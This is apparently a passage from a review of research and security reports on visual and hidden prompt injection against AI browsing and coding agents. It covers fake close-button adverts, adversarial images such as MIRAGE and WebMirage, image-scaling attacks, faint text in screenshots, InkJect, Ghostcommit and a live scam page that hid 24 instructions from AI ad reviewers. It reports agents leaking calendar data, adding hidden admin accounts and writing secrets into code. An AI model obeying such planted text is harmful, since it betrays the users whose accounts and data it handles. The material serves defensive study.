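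The advert had an urgent title and a message claiming that the advert was covering something the agent needed for its task. A button that seemed to close the advert was the advertiser's link, and a person might well have clicked it too. The researchers left all of this visible to people because they consider human visibility less important when an agent works unsupervised.

The agents worked on 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of test websites with tasks that involve pictures, and on 43 browser tasks from OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer. A trial succeeded if the agent clicked the advert. These are the success rates on VisualWebArena for simple agents built on three models, all now superseded:

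| What the agent received | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree (a structured list of page elements) | 73% | 38% | 31% |
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 94% | 67% | 67% |
| Screenshot with numbered elements | 94% | 53% | 40% |

According to the abstract, success rates exceeded 60% in most scenarios. They did so in 17 of the 30 set-ups in the main results, including all ten with GPT-4o, but in only 7 of the 20 with other models. UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate screens, clicked in only 22% and 24% of tasks on the two parts of OSWorld.

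The team also tried other adverts on the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 agents that had both the accessibility tree and a screenshot. Neither agent ever clicked an ordinary coffee advert, and both ignored one that ordered them to disregard their instructions and click. A fake virus warning worked on GPT-4o in 21% of tasks and on Claude in 1%. The false close button probably did much better because it misled the agent into treating the click as a step in the user's task, so the agent didn't have to choose between the user and the advertiser.

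In a further version, GPT-4o used a site's homepage to guess which tasks visitors might have in mind, then worked those tasks into the advert's text. This raised Claude 3.7's click rate from 38% to 64% without a screenshot and from 67% to 77% with one.

The size of the pop-up had a large effect, up to a point. With GPT-4o and numbered elements, a pop-up covering about 8% of the screen succeeded in 94% of tasks. Halving its area cut this to 38%, while enlarging it to 12% of the screen made almost no difference. A banner of the default size, the closest test to the headphone advert, succeeded in 77% of tasks.

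The advert stayed in place until the agent clicked it, so the experiment also gives some evidence about repeated viewing. GPT-4o with a tree and a screenshot clicked after one step on average. Claude 3.7 with numbered elements took 8.5 steps on average in the runs where it clicked, so it must often have passed over the advert several times. The paper doesn't give the chance of a click at each step, which would show how quickly the risk accumulates.

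Warning the agent helped only when the warning was very specific. General advice to ignore distractions or adverts left GPT-4o's click rate above 92%. Naming the false button in the task description cut the rate to 57%, but the same warning in the system prompt cut it only to 89%. A developer would have to know the trick in advance to write such a warning.

The study's main limitation is that its attacks end when the agent clicks the advert. The advert then disappeared and no new page opened, which helps explain why GPT-4o with a tree and a screenshot completed 46% of its tasks with an attack and 45% without one. Wang and colleagues argue that the rest of an attack would be easier, since the attacker controls the page behind the link, but they didn't test this. Agents in *WASP* were often diverted but seldom finished the attacker's task, which is a reason for caution about that claim. Wang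 and colleagues also didn't submit their adverts to a real platform, whose reviewers might reject a false close button.

### Fake buttons, visible and invisible

*Magnetic Ads*, a course project by Navot at the University of Washington, compares a visible trick with an invisible one. Navot attacked visual grounding, the step in which an agent works out where on the screen to click.

The visible trick needs no access to the model. Navot made adverts containing fake page elements and asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, an open model from the research institute Ai2, where to click to get a deal. Finding an advert that worked took fewer than five queries per model, and each model then chose a place inside the advert in all three attempts. The sample is very small, and the models answered one question about a screenshot instead of carrying out a task. But the trick also works on people,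 so there is little reason to doubt that it can fool a model.

For the invisible version, Navot started with normal adverts and computed small pixel changes that made software detect a search bar or a "Buy Now" button inside them. Computing these changes requires white-box access to the detector. Navot had only a laptop, so the target was YOLOv8 Nano, a small object detector trained for the experiment on about 60 screenshots from Amazon, Best Buy and Slickdeals.

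The attack succeeded when the detector reported that the chosen button or search bar was inside the advert, typically with a confidence of 0.6 to 0.7. Changes of up to 5% of the colour range, or about 13 levels, were visible on smooth surfaces but very hard to see on textured ones. With a limit of about 2%, Navot found almost no visible trace, but the image took longer to compute. Navot reports that the adverts also worked on other pages and in other positions, but gives no success rates.

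The altered advert makes YOLO mistake one thing for another. It contains no instruction, and YOLO couldn't follow one because it only draws labelled boxes around objects. An agent that relied on YOLO could follow its user's request faithfully and still click in the wrong place. Navot expects the method to work on large grounding models too, but the experiment doesn't test that. The attack fails when the page appears at a different resolution or when the developer slightly changes how the software prepares images.

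### *MIRAGE* and the picture in the advert slot

Dai and colleagues attacked complete vision-language models instead. They confined the *MIRAGE* attack to a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advert slot or a merchant's picture. A region of that size covers just under 10% of a 1,280 by 720 screenshot.

The attack creates its image with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. It starts with the picture already in the slot and adds some noise, but not enough to destroy the picture. As the diffusion model removes the noise, the software repeatedly pastes the unfinished picture into the screenshot and runs the whole screenshot through the target model. It calculates which changes to the picture would make the target model more likely to write the attacker's chosen action, then makes them. The diffusion model has learned what natural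 pictures look like, which helps keep the result plausible as an advert.

Two additions strengthen the attack. The first pushes the generator away from its usual smooth path between noise and picture, so the search is less likely to get stuck on an image that doesn't work. The second changes pixels by up to 16 levels, as in the single-image experiments, but only in the darker parts of the picture, where people are less likely to notice.

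Against one model, the full method succeeded in 95.7% of cases, compared with 73.6% for the pixel changes alone. Applying the pixel changes to the whole region raised the rate to 97.4% but made the image look less like the original.

The team used 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of real web tasks with saved screenshots. In one example, the user wants to add *The Wire* to a watchlist, and the attacker wants the agent to click a button in an advert that lists where to watch the programme. The attacker's targets were proposed by Google's Gemini and checked by people.

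SeeAct writes out an action and then selects an element, and Dai and colleagues scored both stages. The first stage counted as a success if the written action was close enough in meaning to the target or named the target action and element. The second counted only if SeeAct chose the exact target action and element. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the team ran with a browser plug-in, completes both stages in one step.

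| Agent and model | Visible command in the region | WebInject | *MIRAGE*, written action | *MIRAGE*, selected element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 6.0% | 75.4% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 11B | 8.6% | 18.4% | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 3.7% | 17.2% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.0% | 41.7% | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.7% | 25.8% | n/a | 98.5% |

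The columns for the visible command and WebInject give the rate for the selected element. WebInject is an earlier attack that changes pixels across the whole page. The team had to rebuild it without the original code and left out one of its features, so the comparison may understate how well it works.

The visible command is the easiest attack in the table to carry out, because it needs no access to the model. A second wording, which told the agent to ignore its context, reached 27.0% on SeeAct with Qwen and 44.2% on OpenClaw. An advertiser targeting an agent that uses a small open model could therefore have some success with plain text, if the platform accepted the advert.

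The test conditions partly explain the very high rates in *MIRAGE*. The algorithm takes the exact screenshot and the user's request as inputs, and it stops once the agent gives the answer the attacker wants. The rates therefore measure how often the algorithm could find a working image for a case it had already seen. A real advertiser has to upload one image before anyone makes a request, and the rates don't measure how well that image would work for the next customer. Computing an image took about an hour on average, so an advertiser couldn't easily make a new one for each visitor.

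Dai and colleagues acknowledge that performance drops when an agent uses a different screen resolution. They suggest computing each image over many sizes, but don't report results for this.

The experiments also tested images on models other than the ones used to compute them. Across six pairings of models, the agent selected the attacker's element in 10.5% of cases on average. Images computed on LLaVA succeeded in 8.4% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The simple visible command succeeded in 13.5% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 5.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an hour of computing gave an attacker no consistent advantage over writing the command on the advert.

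The evidence that people wouldn't notice the images is also weaker than it seems. Thirty participants each saw ten pairs of screenshots, one with *MIRAGE* and one with another attack, and chose the one that looked malicious. The paper states that they chose *MIRAGE* only 8 times, but the figures in its table add up to 22 out of 300 comparisons. That is still low, but most of the other attacks put obvious text or pop-ups on the page, and participants never compared *MIRAGE* with an untouched page. The paper also reports that the changes can be noticeable on simple, light backgrounds, which are common in product adverts.

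### Can a small patch capture the model's attention?

Dai and colleagues attribute their results to "local attention collapse". They argue that a small region can draw so much of the model's attention that the rest of the page has little effect.

The arithmetic behind the claim, which the banner example introduced, is sound. Suppose a page has 95 ordinary patches and the attacker controls 5 more. Each ordinary patch has a relevance score of 0, and each of the attacker's patches has a score of s. The attacker's share of the attention is then:

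share = 5eˢ / (95 + 5eˢ)

If s is 0, all the patches count equally and the attacker's share is 5%. If s is 3, eˢ is about 20.1, so the share is 100.4 / 195.4, or about 51%. If s is 5, eˢ is about 148.4 and the share is about 89%.

The attacker's patches reach half of the total when s equals the natural logarithm of 95/5, about 2.9. With 950 ordinary patches instead of 95, s would have to be about 5.2, so making the rest of the page ten times larger raises the required score by only 2.3 points.

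But an attacker can't directly set the scores that this calculation starts with. A score depends on how well a patch's numbers match those of the token being updated, and the attacker can influence the patch's numbers only by changing pixels, within the limits on visible change. Each layer also runs several attention calculations in parallel units called heads, and a patch that dominates one head may get little weight in another.

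Attention weights determine how much each image patch contributes to the answer, and other numbers carry the content it contributes. An attack could change that content while barely changing the weights, so high success rates could result from a change in either.

The direct evidence in the paper is thin. It includes a LLaVA heatmap for a single page and token, which shows attention moving towards the altered region. The researchers offer it only "as a reference", because attention in these models is complex. They also report, without giving measurements, that disturbing the generator's path shifts attention towards the region.

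A stronger test would measure the region's share of attention in all 163 tasks, across every layer and head, and compare successful attacks with failed ones. Researchers could then hold attention to the region at its normal level while the model runs. If the attack stopped working, the change in attention would be the likely cause of its success. Attention collapse is a reasonable hypothesis about *MIRAGE*, but the experiments don't establish it.

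### From the altered image to the browser's click

A web page rarely looks the same twice, since a shop may reorder its products or load different ones. This is a problem for an attacker because many agents give each item on a page a temporary label, such as A, B or C, and choose an item by writing its label. An image that makes the model write "C" helps the attacker only while the attacker's product is labelled C.

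Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, built an attack called WebMirage around this problem. Despite its name, it comes from a different team, at the University of Utah. The attacker has the agent's code and its open model while preparing the image, but can supply only one picture, such as a product thumbnail or a profile photo, without knowing the user's exact request or where on the page the picture will appear.

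The researchers first identified the places on a page where similar items can appear, such as the cells of a product grid. They put the attacker's picture in different cells, filled the others with competing products, and recalculated the labels for each arrangement. The software then searched for one set of pixel changes that worked well on average across the arrangements. This is the usual search for a perturbation, applied to one image across varying pages.

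An agent's code typically extracts a label and an action from the model's text and discards the rest, including any reasoning, so an attacker usually doesn't need to control the model's explanation. The researchers also traced which words reach the browser and fitted the image only to those. This cut the average target length from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

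The team tested the web agents SeeAct and WebVoyager, along with two versions of the VisualWebArena agent, using six open models in all. Of the 2,250 tasks, 1,710 took place on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Walmart and Airbnb. The researchers replaced the pictures in their own browser, so they never uploaded an altered image to these sites.

A trial succeeded only if the browser carried out the click on the attacker's item. The team kept only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack, picking a different item. This rules out lucky choices, but it also limits the 91.9% to tasks the agent had already completed properly. The best of three earlier attacks averaged 17.4%, but it targeted one fixed label, which put it at a disadvantage whenever the labels changed.

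The 91.9% was measured with new requests, but on page arrangements that the researchers had used to compute the images. When the site moved the item or changed its neighbours, success rates for SeeAct fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on retail, accommodation and tutoring sites. On a home-services site, they fell by 5.2 to 8.1 points, to between 61% and 75%. In a separate test, rewording the requests reduced the average from 94.1% to 89.8%. These tests reflect a real merchant's situation much better than fitting an image to one known request, as *MIRAGE* does.

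The team also let SeeAct continue to the end of the task. It chose the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. In the 265 runs where it chose the item but didn't finish, the cause was usually a login page, a pop-up or a loading error, and it changed course by itself in only 25. The gap between diversion and completion is much smaller than in *WASP*, probably because buying the wrong guitar takes the same steps as buying the right one. In *WASP*, the agent has to abandon its original task to delete a project or change an email address.

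The attack also worked better when the altered picture was larger. In a controlled test, its success rate averaged 97.4% when the picture covered 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. The attack is therefore less effective in a small thumbnail than in a large product photograph.

The largest limit on the attack is the attacker's access to the model. Images computed on one model succeeded in 81 to 94% of cases on closely related models, but in only 5 to 24% on models from other families. The team didn't test commercial models or agents that choose screen coordinates instead of labelled items, and the open models in its main experiments were already old by 2026.

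Swapping the pictures locally also avoided the processing that a website might apply to uploads. When the researchers compressed all the product pictures as JPEGs, the attack still succeeded in 75.2% of cases. In the earlier experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, however, compression removed most of the effect of the altered images. The two experiments used different models, goals and limits on pixel changes, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

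Replacing the simple labels with random six-character codes reduced WebMirage's success on retail sites from 93.8% to 11.7%. But the agent's accuracy when it wasn't under attack also fell, from 100% to 15.9%, so it had mostly stopped working. Han and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to use such codes, though nobody knows whether the protection would still work after that training.

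### How agents respond to ordinary promotion

An agent may choose a promoted product without any injection. Researchers therefore need to know how much ordinary marketing would have changed the agent's choice before they can judge the effect of an attack.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured this on a mock shopping site. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, and asked agents to choose. The figures below come from the October 2025 version and cover Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with nearly 4,000 sets of products for each model. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) lists a later, four-page version in the proceedings of the ACM Web Conference 2026.

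The researchers estimated an effect, β, for each feature. A product that starts with a probability p of being chosen then has this new probability:

new probability = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of a "Sponsored" tag was −0.135, so a product with a 10% chance of selection fell to 8.9%. The results for all three models were:

| Product that starts at 10% | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
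|---|---|---|---|
| With a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were therefore slightly less likely to choose something marked as an advert, and much more likely to choose something the platform appeared to endorse. A merchant can't normally award itself the platform's badge, but it could draw one inside a product photograph. The study doesn't test whether agents would treat it as genuine.

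Paying for an advert can still help the seller, because it often buys a better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product chosen 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. By the formula above, a "Sponsored" tag would reduce that only from about 22% to about 20%.

Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much. They also favoured some positions when they received a plain text list with no pictures, so a page's appearance doesn't fully explain the preference. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes a similar shopping experiment in which prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shifted agents' decisions.

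In another test, Allouah and colleagues asked a second AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the combinations of product type and model showed no significant change, but the largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone case.

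These numbers will change as developers update their models, and according to the paper's abstract, an update can drastically reshuffle market shares. They are still a useful comparison for the pale grey line on the headphone banner. If that line raised the headphones' share by five points, the advertiser would have gained about as much as an average seller gained from an honest rewrite with GPT-4.1. An experiment on hidden ranking instructions therefore needs one control group that sees ordinary sales copy and another that sees no advert.

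## Demonstrations against released products

Most of the agents in these experiments were research software that few people use for shopping. Security researchers have also attacked products that were publicly available at the time. Some demonstrations went as far as stealing data, unlike most of the laboratory tests. But the researchers typically show that an attack succeeded without reporting how often it failed.

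### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security consultancy Trail of Bits published on 21 August 2025, describes an attack on Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that runs in a text terminal. The user gave the assistant an image that looked harmless. The system shrank the image before passing it to the Gemini model, and instructions that were invisible at full size appeared in the smaller version. The model followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

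The theft also depended on the assistant's setup. The team had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links online accounts, using a default configuration that approved every tool request without asking the user. If the assistant had asked first, the user could have stopped the email.

The same method worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. It also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google's console for developers, which displayed the large image while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits describes the theft in detail only for Gemini CLI. The post doesn't include a reply from Google or Genspark, or mention whether either fixed the problem.

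To shrink an image, software has to replace many pixels with one. The simplest method, called nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel and discards the rest. Suppose the software reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping the top left pixel of every 4 by 4 block, which is one pixel in sixteen. In this 12 by 12 image, # is a black pixel and a dot is a white one:

```
# . . . # . . . # . . .
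. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
```

A person would see a few specks. The software keeps nine of the 144 pixels, including all five black ones, and produces a letter T:

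```
# # #
. # .
. # .
```

The other 135 pixels have no effect on what the model receives, so the attacker can use them to show people a photograph. But if the whole image moves one pixel to the right, the software keeps only white pixels and the letter disappears.

Other methods blend neighbouring pixels. If the software weighted all sixteen pixels equally, a block with one black pixel would have a brightness of about 239 out of 255, so the T would be pale grey on white.

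Bicubic interpolation, the method Trail of Bits explains in most detail, computes each pixel of the shrunken image as a weighted sum of a 4 by 4 block of original pixels. In one common version, the four central pixels each have a weight of about 0.35, and the other twelve have small weights, most of them slightly negative. If an attacker brightens only the central four by 40 levels, the block's average brightness rises by 10 levels, but the resulting pixel becomes about 56 levels brighter.

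Trail of Bits exploited this using pictures with large dark areas. Their software calculated small changes to the most heavily weighted pixels, so that the area around the hidden letters would turn red when the picture shrank. The letters hardly changed from black, so they stood out against the red.

The attacker needs to know how the product shrinks images, because image libraries can produce different results from the same basic method. Trail of Bits worked this out without access to the model's internals by giving each product test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and looking for characteristic distortions. Unlike *MIRAGE*, the attack doesn't depend on pixel changes fitted to one model, because the shrunken image contains ordinary letters.

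The attack would probably be harder with a banner on a web page. The browser draws the banner at the size of its slot, and the agent's software may then shrink a screenshot of the whole page. An advertiser would have to predict both steps and the banner's exact position. An AI advert reviewer that receives the original file would be an easier target.

SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that image-scaling attacks on AI aren't new. According to Trail of Bits, earlier ones mainly targeted computer vision systems that required images of a fixed size. An attacker has more to gain from an agent with access to email or a calendar, because the hidden text can direct the agent to act. The 2025 Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* extends the idea to audio conversion and other steps that change a file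 before the model receives it.

To catch hidden instructions, people and scanners should inspect the image the model receives, after the last resizing step. Someone who checks only the original file could approve a photograph that looks harmless but shows a command once it is resized.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a product has to change an image, it should show the user the result, even in a text terminal. The company advises against relying on whichever shrinking method seems safest, because attackers aren't limited to the three common ones it studied. It considers the strongest defence to be broader protections against prompt injection, including a rule that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

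A preview helps only if someone looks at it, and an agent that collects images while browsing may have nobody watching. A preview also does little to reveal text that is faint at every size.

### Faint text in Comet's screenshots

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can answer questions about screenshots and use the browser on the user's behalf. On 21 October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that faint text on a page could take control of this assistant. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

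Researchers hid instructions in an image by writing them in faint light blue on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked about it, Comet treated the hidden words as commands and followed them using its browser tools. The attack began only when the user took the screenshot. A shopper who captured the page with the headphone banner and asked which pair to buy would give Comet the banner's grey line in the same way.

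Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used OCR to extract the text, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet isn't open source. If they are right, the hidden words reached the model as typed text alongside the user's question. That could make the attack stronger, since the models in *Render Before Reading* strongly favoured typed instructions over conflicting ones in images. OCR would also give Perplexity a transcript to check for commands before the model received it.

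An assistant like Comet's can do a lot of damage because it works inside the user's logged-in accounts. Browsers' same-origin policy stops code on one website from reading data on another, but it doesn't help when the assistant itself visits both sites for the user. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* describes an earlier demonstration by Brave, in which a Reddit comment led Comet to fetch a one-time passcode from the user's Gmail and post it in the comments. Beebom described that flaw as only partly fixed.

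Brave reported the screenshot attack to Perplexity on 1 October, gave notice of publication the next day and published the details on 21 October. Its post includes no reply from Perplexity and mentions no fix, so it's unclear from the post whether the attack still worked at publication.

The same post describes a different weakness in Fellou, another AI browser. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. When a user asked it to open a website, it sent the page's text to its model, so the user only had to ask for the attacker's site. Brave reported the weakness on 20 August, two months before publishing the post, and again mentions no reply or fix.

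Brave also found a prompt injection in a third browser, Opera Neon, and delayed publishing the details at Opera's request. Brave's post contains no other indication of how any of the three companies responded.

### InkJect and the image that looks blank

DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells security software for AI systems, announced an attack called InkJect on 1 July. The attacker puts an image containing hidden instructions in a public code repository. When a developer later asks a model to build something using that repository, the model reads the image.

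In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a member login system with an administrator account whose credentials gave the attacker full access. It didn't tell the developer that it had added anything.

The researchers hid the text in two ways. The first was to write white text on a white background, so that the image looked blank. The text must have differed slightly from the background, or the file must have stored the difference another way, such as through transparency, because a model could not read letters identical to their background. The second was to skew or distort the letters until OCR could no longer read them but the model still could.

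DeepKeep names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 as vulnerable. In its release, DeepKeep says that success rates varied between the models but doesn't give the rates. It told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack, but the release doesn't include a reply from either company or mention a fix.

Antipov (2026) summarises DeepKeep's own blog post in the Russian-language article *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*. He reports that all four models followed the hidden instructions with both hiding methods. In his slightly different example, a user asks a model to put a website from a public repository online and gets an extra administrator account. This could be a second test or a looser description of the first.

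According to DeepKeep, the models would have refused the same commands if they had been given as ordinary text. This appears to conflict with *Render Before Reading*, which found that turning typed documents into pictures made attacks less successful, including on GPT-5.4 mini, one of the models DeepKeep names.

Both findings could be true. The commands in the two experiments may have been very different. A new login system doesn't contradict a request to work on a website, so a model could easily wrongly treat it as part of the project's plans. DeepKeep would need to publish success rates for the same commands in both forms to show that the image made the difference.

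DeepKeep also exaggerates how new the problem is. Its release mentions "little more than a single academic paper" on this kind of attack. But Zhu's experiments with faint text appeared in 2025, as did work by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues on images that steer a model's answers. Trail of Bits had used text in images to attack several commercial products almost a year before InkJect.

### Why one model obeys in one tool and refuses in another

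DeepKeep's release doesn't name the coding tool in which the models ran. This is a serious omission, because another attack from 2026 suggests that an attack's success can depend on the tool.

Rankiteo's *'Ghostcommit' hides prompt injection in images to fool AI agents, steal secrets* describes work by Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. The attacker proposes a change that adds two files to a software project: an image containing hidden instructions, and an AGENTS.md file that refers to the image. Coding agents read AGENTS.md to learn a project's conventions. Such a change has a fair chance of being accepted, since a survey cited by Rankiteo of 6,480 proposed changes to 300 public projects found that 73% of the accepted ones had received no substantive review from a person or a bot.

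Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) compares three coding tools. In Cursor and Antigravity, Claude Sonnet read the image, followed the supposed convention and wrote the project's secrets into its source code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, the same model read the same convention and refused, saying that leaking secrets would be inappropriate. Claude Code also refused with every other model the researchers tried.

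A coding tool is a program built around a model, and developers often call it a harness. It affects the model's response to a hidden instruction at several points:

- **Reading files.** The harness controls which files the model can open. A model that never receives the image can't follow its instructions.
- **Setting rules.** The harness adds standing instructions before the user's request, such as a ban on copying passwords into code.
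- **Labelling material.** The harness can present AGENTS.md as rules to follow or as text from a stranger. An image mentioned in a trusted file may gain some of that file's authority.
- **Allowing actions.** The harness can carry out the model's actions immediately or ask the user first. It can also block some actions altogether.

Claude Code refused with different models, which suggests that its harness contributed to the result. The comparison doesn't show which part of the harness was responsible, because the three tools differ in many ways. A better test would keep the model, image and task the same and change one part of a single tool, for example by removing a rule about secrets, to see whether the model still refuses. Researchers would need to run each version many times.

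A list of vulnerable models, such as DeepKeep's, describes only part of what the researchers tested. "Claude Sonnet 4.6 is vulnerable", for example, leaves out the tool, its version and settings, and the accounts the tool could use.

### How much a demonstration can establish

A demonstration shows that a product can fail in one configuration. This is enough to disprove a claim that the product never follows hidden instructions. It can also expose a specific weakness, such as the configuration that let Gemini CLI send calendar data without asking the user.

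A demonstration against a released product doesn't measure how often the failure happens. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a researcher who tries the attack 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 63%. A video of that success would look the same as one of an attack that works every time.

Researchers also have good reason to adjust an attack until it works and to report results from the product where it worked best. This is a sensible way to find security flaws, but it tends to make attacks look more reliable than they are.

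A few refusals are similarly weak evidence of safety. If a product refuses an attack ten times in a row, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker who reaches many people. If 1,000 agents read an image whose hidden instructions work 1% of the time, the attack would succeed ten times on average.

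The finders' commercial interests are also relevant. In its release, DeepKeep claims that existing security systems have "no way to detect" InkJect, and then promotes its own protection. Brave was planning AI features for its browser when it published flaws in its competitors' products. Trail of Bits sells security advice. The finders therefore have a reason to emphasise how serious and widespread the attacks are, though this doesn't make the attacks less real.

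How easily outsiders can repeat a demonstration is a better guide to how far to trust it. Trail of Bits' work is the easiest to repeat because the company explained its method and released Anamorpher, a free tool for making and studying images with hidden instructions. Brave named the product and described the text's colours and the user's actions. DeepKeep's release on InkJect named the models but left out the tool and the success rates, so an outsider who failed to reproduce the attack couldn't tell whether the claim was wrong or the set-up was different.

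These results also go out of date quickly. A company can change a product's model, image processing or permissions without announcing it, so the demonstrations from 2025 are poor evidence about the same products in October 2026. A new test should include fresh wordings and images, because a company can block a published example without fixing the underlying weakness.

The attackers' goals in these demonstrations also differ from the advertiser's in the headphone banner case. The attackers wanted private data, control of a browser or access to a website, and each product had tools that could provide it. An advertiser only needs the agent to favor its product slightly in a recommendation. This doesn't require a suspicious email or a new administrator account, so asking the user to approve sensitive actions would do little to prevent it.

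## Hidden instructions found on live web pages

The attacks described so far used pages, images and files that researchers prepared themselves. Several security teams have also searched the public web for instructions planted by other people. The best documented marketing case is a scam advert for "military glasses", which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in December 2025.

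### The advert for military glasses

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026, describes the page, which advertises sunglasses with supposed military technology and includes invented reader comments and a button for a special discount. Clicking the button reveals a second one, which leads to a checkout on another website.

The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI advert reviewer approve the product. The hidden text claimed that new instructions had replaced the reviewer's old ones and that a compliance team had already validated the advert. It also repeated the verdict the advertiser wanted. As far as Unit 42 knows, nobody had previously reported a live injection aimed at AI advert review.

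The instructions were on the web page, not in a banner, so they could affect only a reviewer that also opens the page the advert links to.

Unit 42 found the instructions but says it is "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed advert checker. Some press accounts report the opposite. AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* covers the case under the heading "The First Confirmed Case: Bypassing Ad Moderation". Unit 42 probably contributed to the confusion by calling the case the "First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass" in its own heading.

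The attackers also numbered each layer in the code and labelled it with the method it used. The labels look like a checklist and do nothing to deceive a reviewer, so the attackers may have been testing which methods worked.

According to Unit 42, repeating an instruction in many forms improves the attacker's chances because only one form has to get past the security tools. This is true of a tool that removes suspicious passages one at a time, but repetition helps a tool that rejects the whole page after a single detection. If such a tool had an independent 10% chance of spotting each attempt, the probability of missing all 24 attempts would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8%.

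### Ways of making text invisible

The page used most of the known ways of hiding text in web code. Whether an agent receives the hidden text depends on what its software extracts from the page. Some agents get the full HTML, some get plain text with the tags removed, and others get the accessibility tree, which browsers also provide to screen readers.

| Method | Who would normally receive the text | Who would not |
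|---|---|---|
| Zero size: the letters or their container have no height | Agents that read HTML or extracted text | Screenshot agents |
| Transparency: the letters are fully see-through | Agents that read HTML, extracted text or the accessibility tree | Screenshot agents |
| Matching colours, such as white on white | Agents that read HTML, extracted text or the accessibility tree | Screenshot agents, if the colours are identical |
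| Off-screen placement, thousands of pixels to the left | Agents that read HTML, extracted text or the accessibility tree | Screenshot agents |
| Display switched off in the page's styling | Agents that read HTML or text extracted directly from it | Screenshot agents and those that use the accessibility tree |
| Text in an HTML attribute, a setting inside an element's tag | Agents that read the full HTML | Screenshot agents and most that read extracted text |
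| Text in the code of an SVG, an image format made of written drawing commands | Agents that read the SVG's code | Screenshot agents, unless the image displays the text |
| Text assembled by a script at run time | Agents that read the page's code after the script has run | Agents that read only the original HTML |
| Invisible Unicode characters between letters | Agents that read HTML or extracted text | Screenshot agents, which see the words without the extra characters |

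Off-screen text stays in the accessibility tree because developers often use it to give blind visitors an explanation that sighted visitors don't need, so an agent can't simply discard all of it. Attributes also have legitimate uses, such as holding the description of a banner, which many agents read even when they ignore other attributes.

An agent that reads a page's code can read text inside an SVG image if the drawing commands are part of the page's HTML. If the page only links to a separate SVG file, the agent sees the file's address and would have to open the file to read the text. The military glasses page put its text in a section marked as text rather than markup, but a language model that receives the raw code can still read it.

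Scanners that check only the HTML a server sends miss text that a script assembles in the browser. On the military glasses page, the script held an encoded instruction, decoded it in the browser and added it to the page as invisible text. It waited before doing this, to avoid scanners that check a page as soon as it loads. An agent that fetches the page without running scripts would receive only the encoded version, which some models can decode.

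The invisible Unicode characters hid the wording from filters. They have no width, so a word looks normal to a person even with one between every pair of letters. Software searching for that exact word won't find it, but a capable model can often still read it. People can read it too, so the attacker needs another method to hide it from them. The page used several other tricks against filters, including Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones and commands split across several elements.

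Nearly all these methods target agents that read page code. An agent that works from screenshots would miss most of the 24 attempts, but it would be exposed to the pale grey line on the headphone banner, which doesn't quite match its background.

### How common the instructions are

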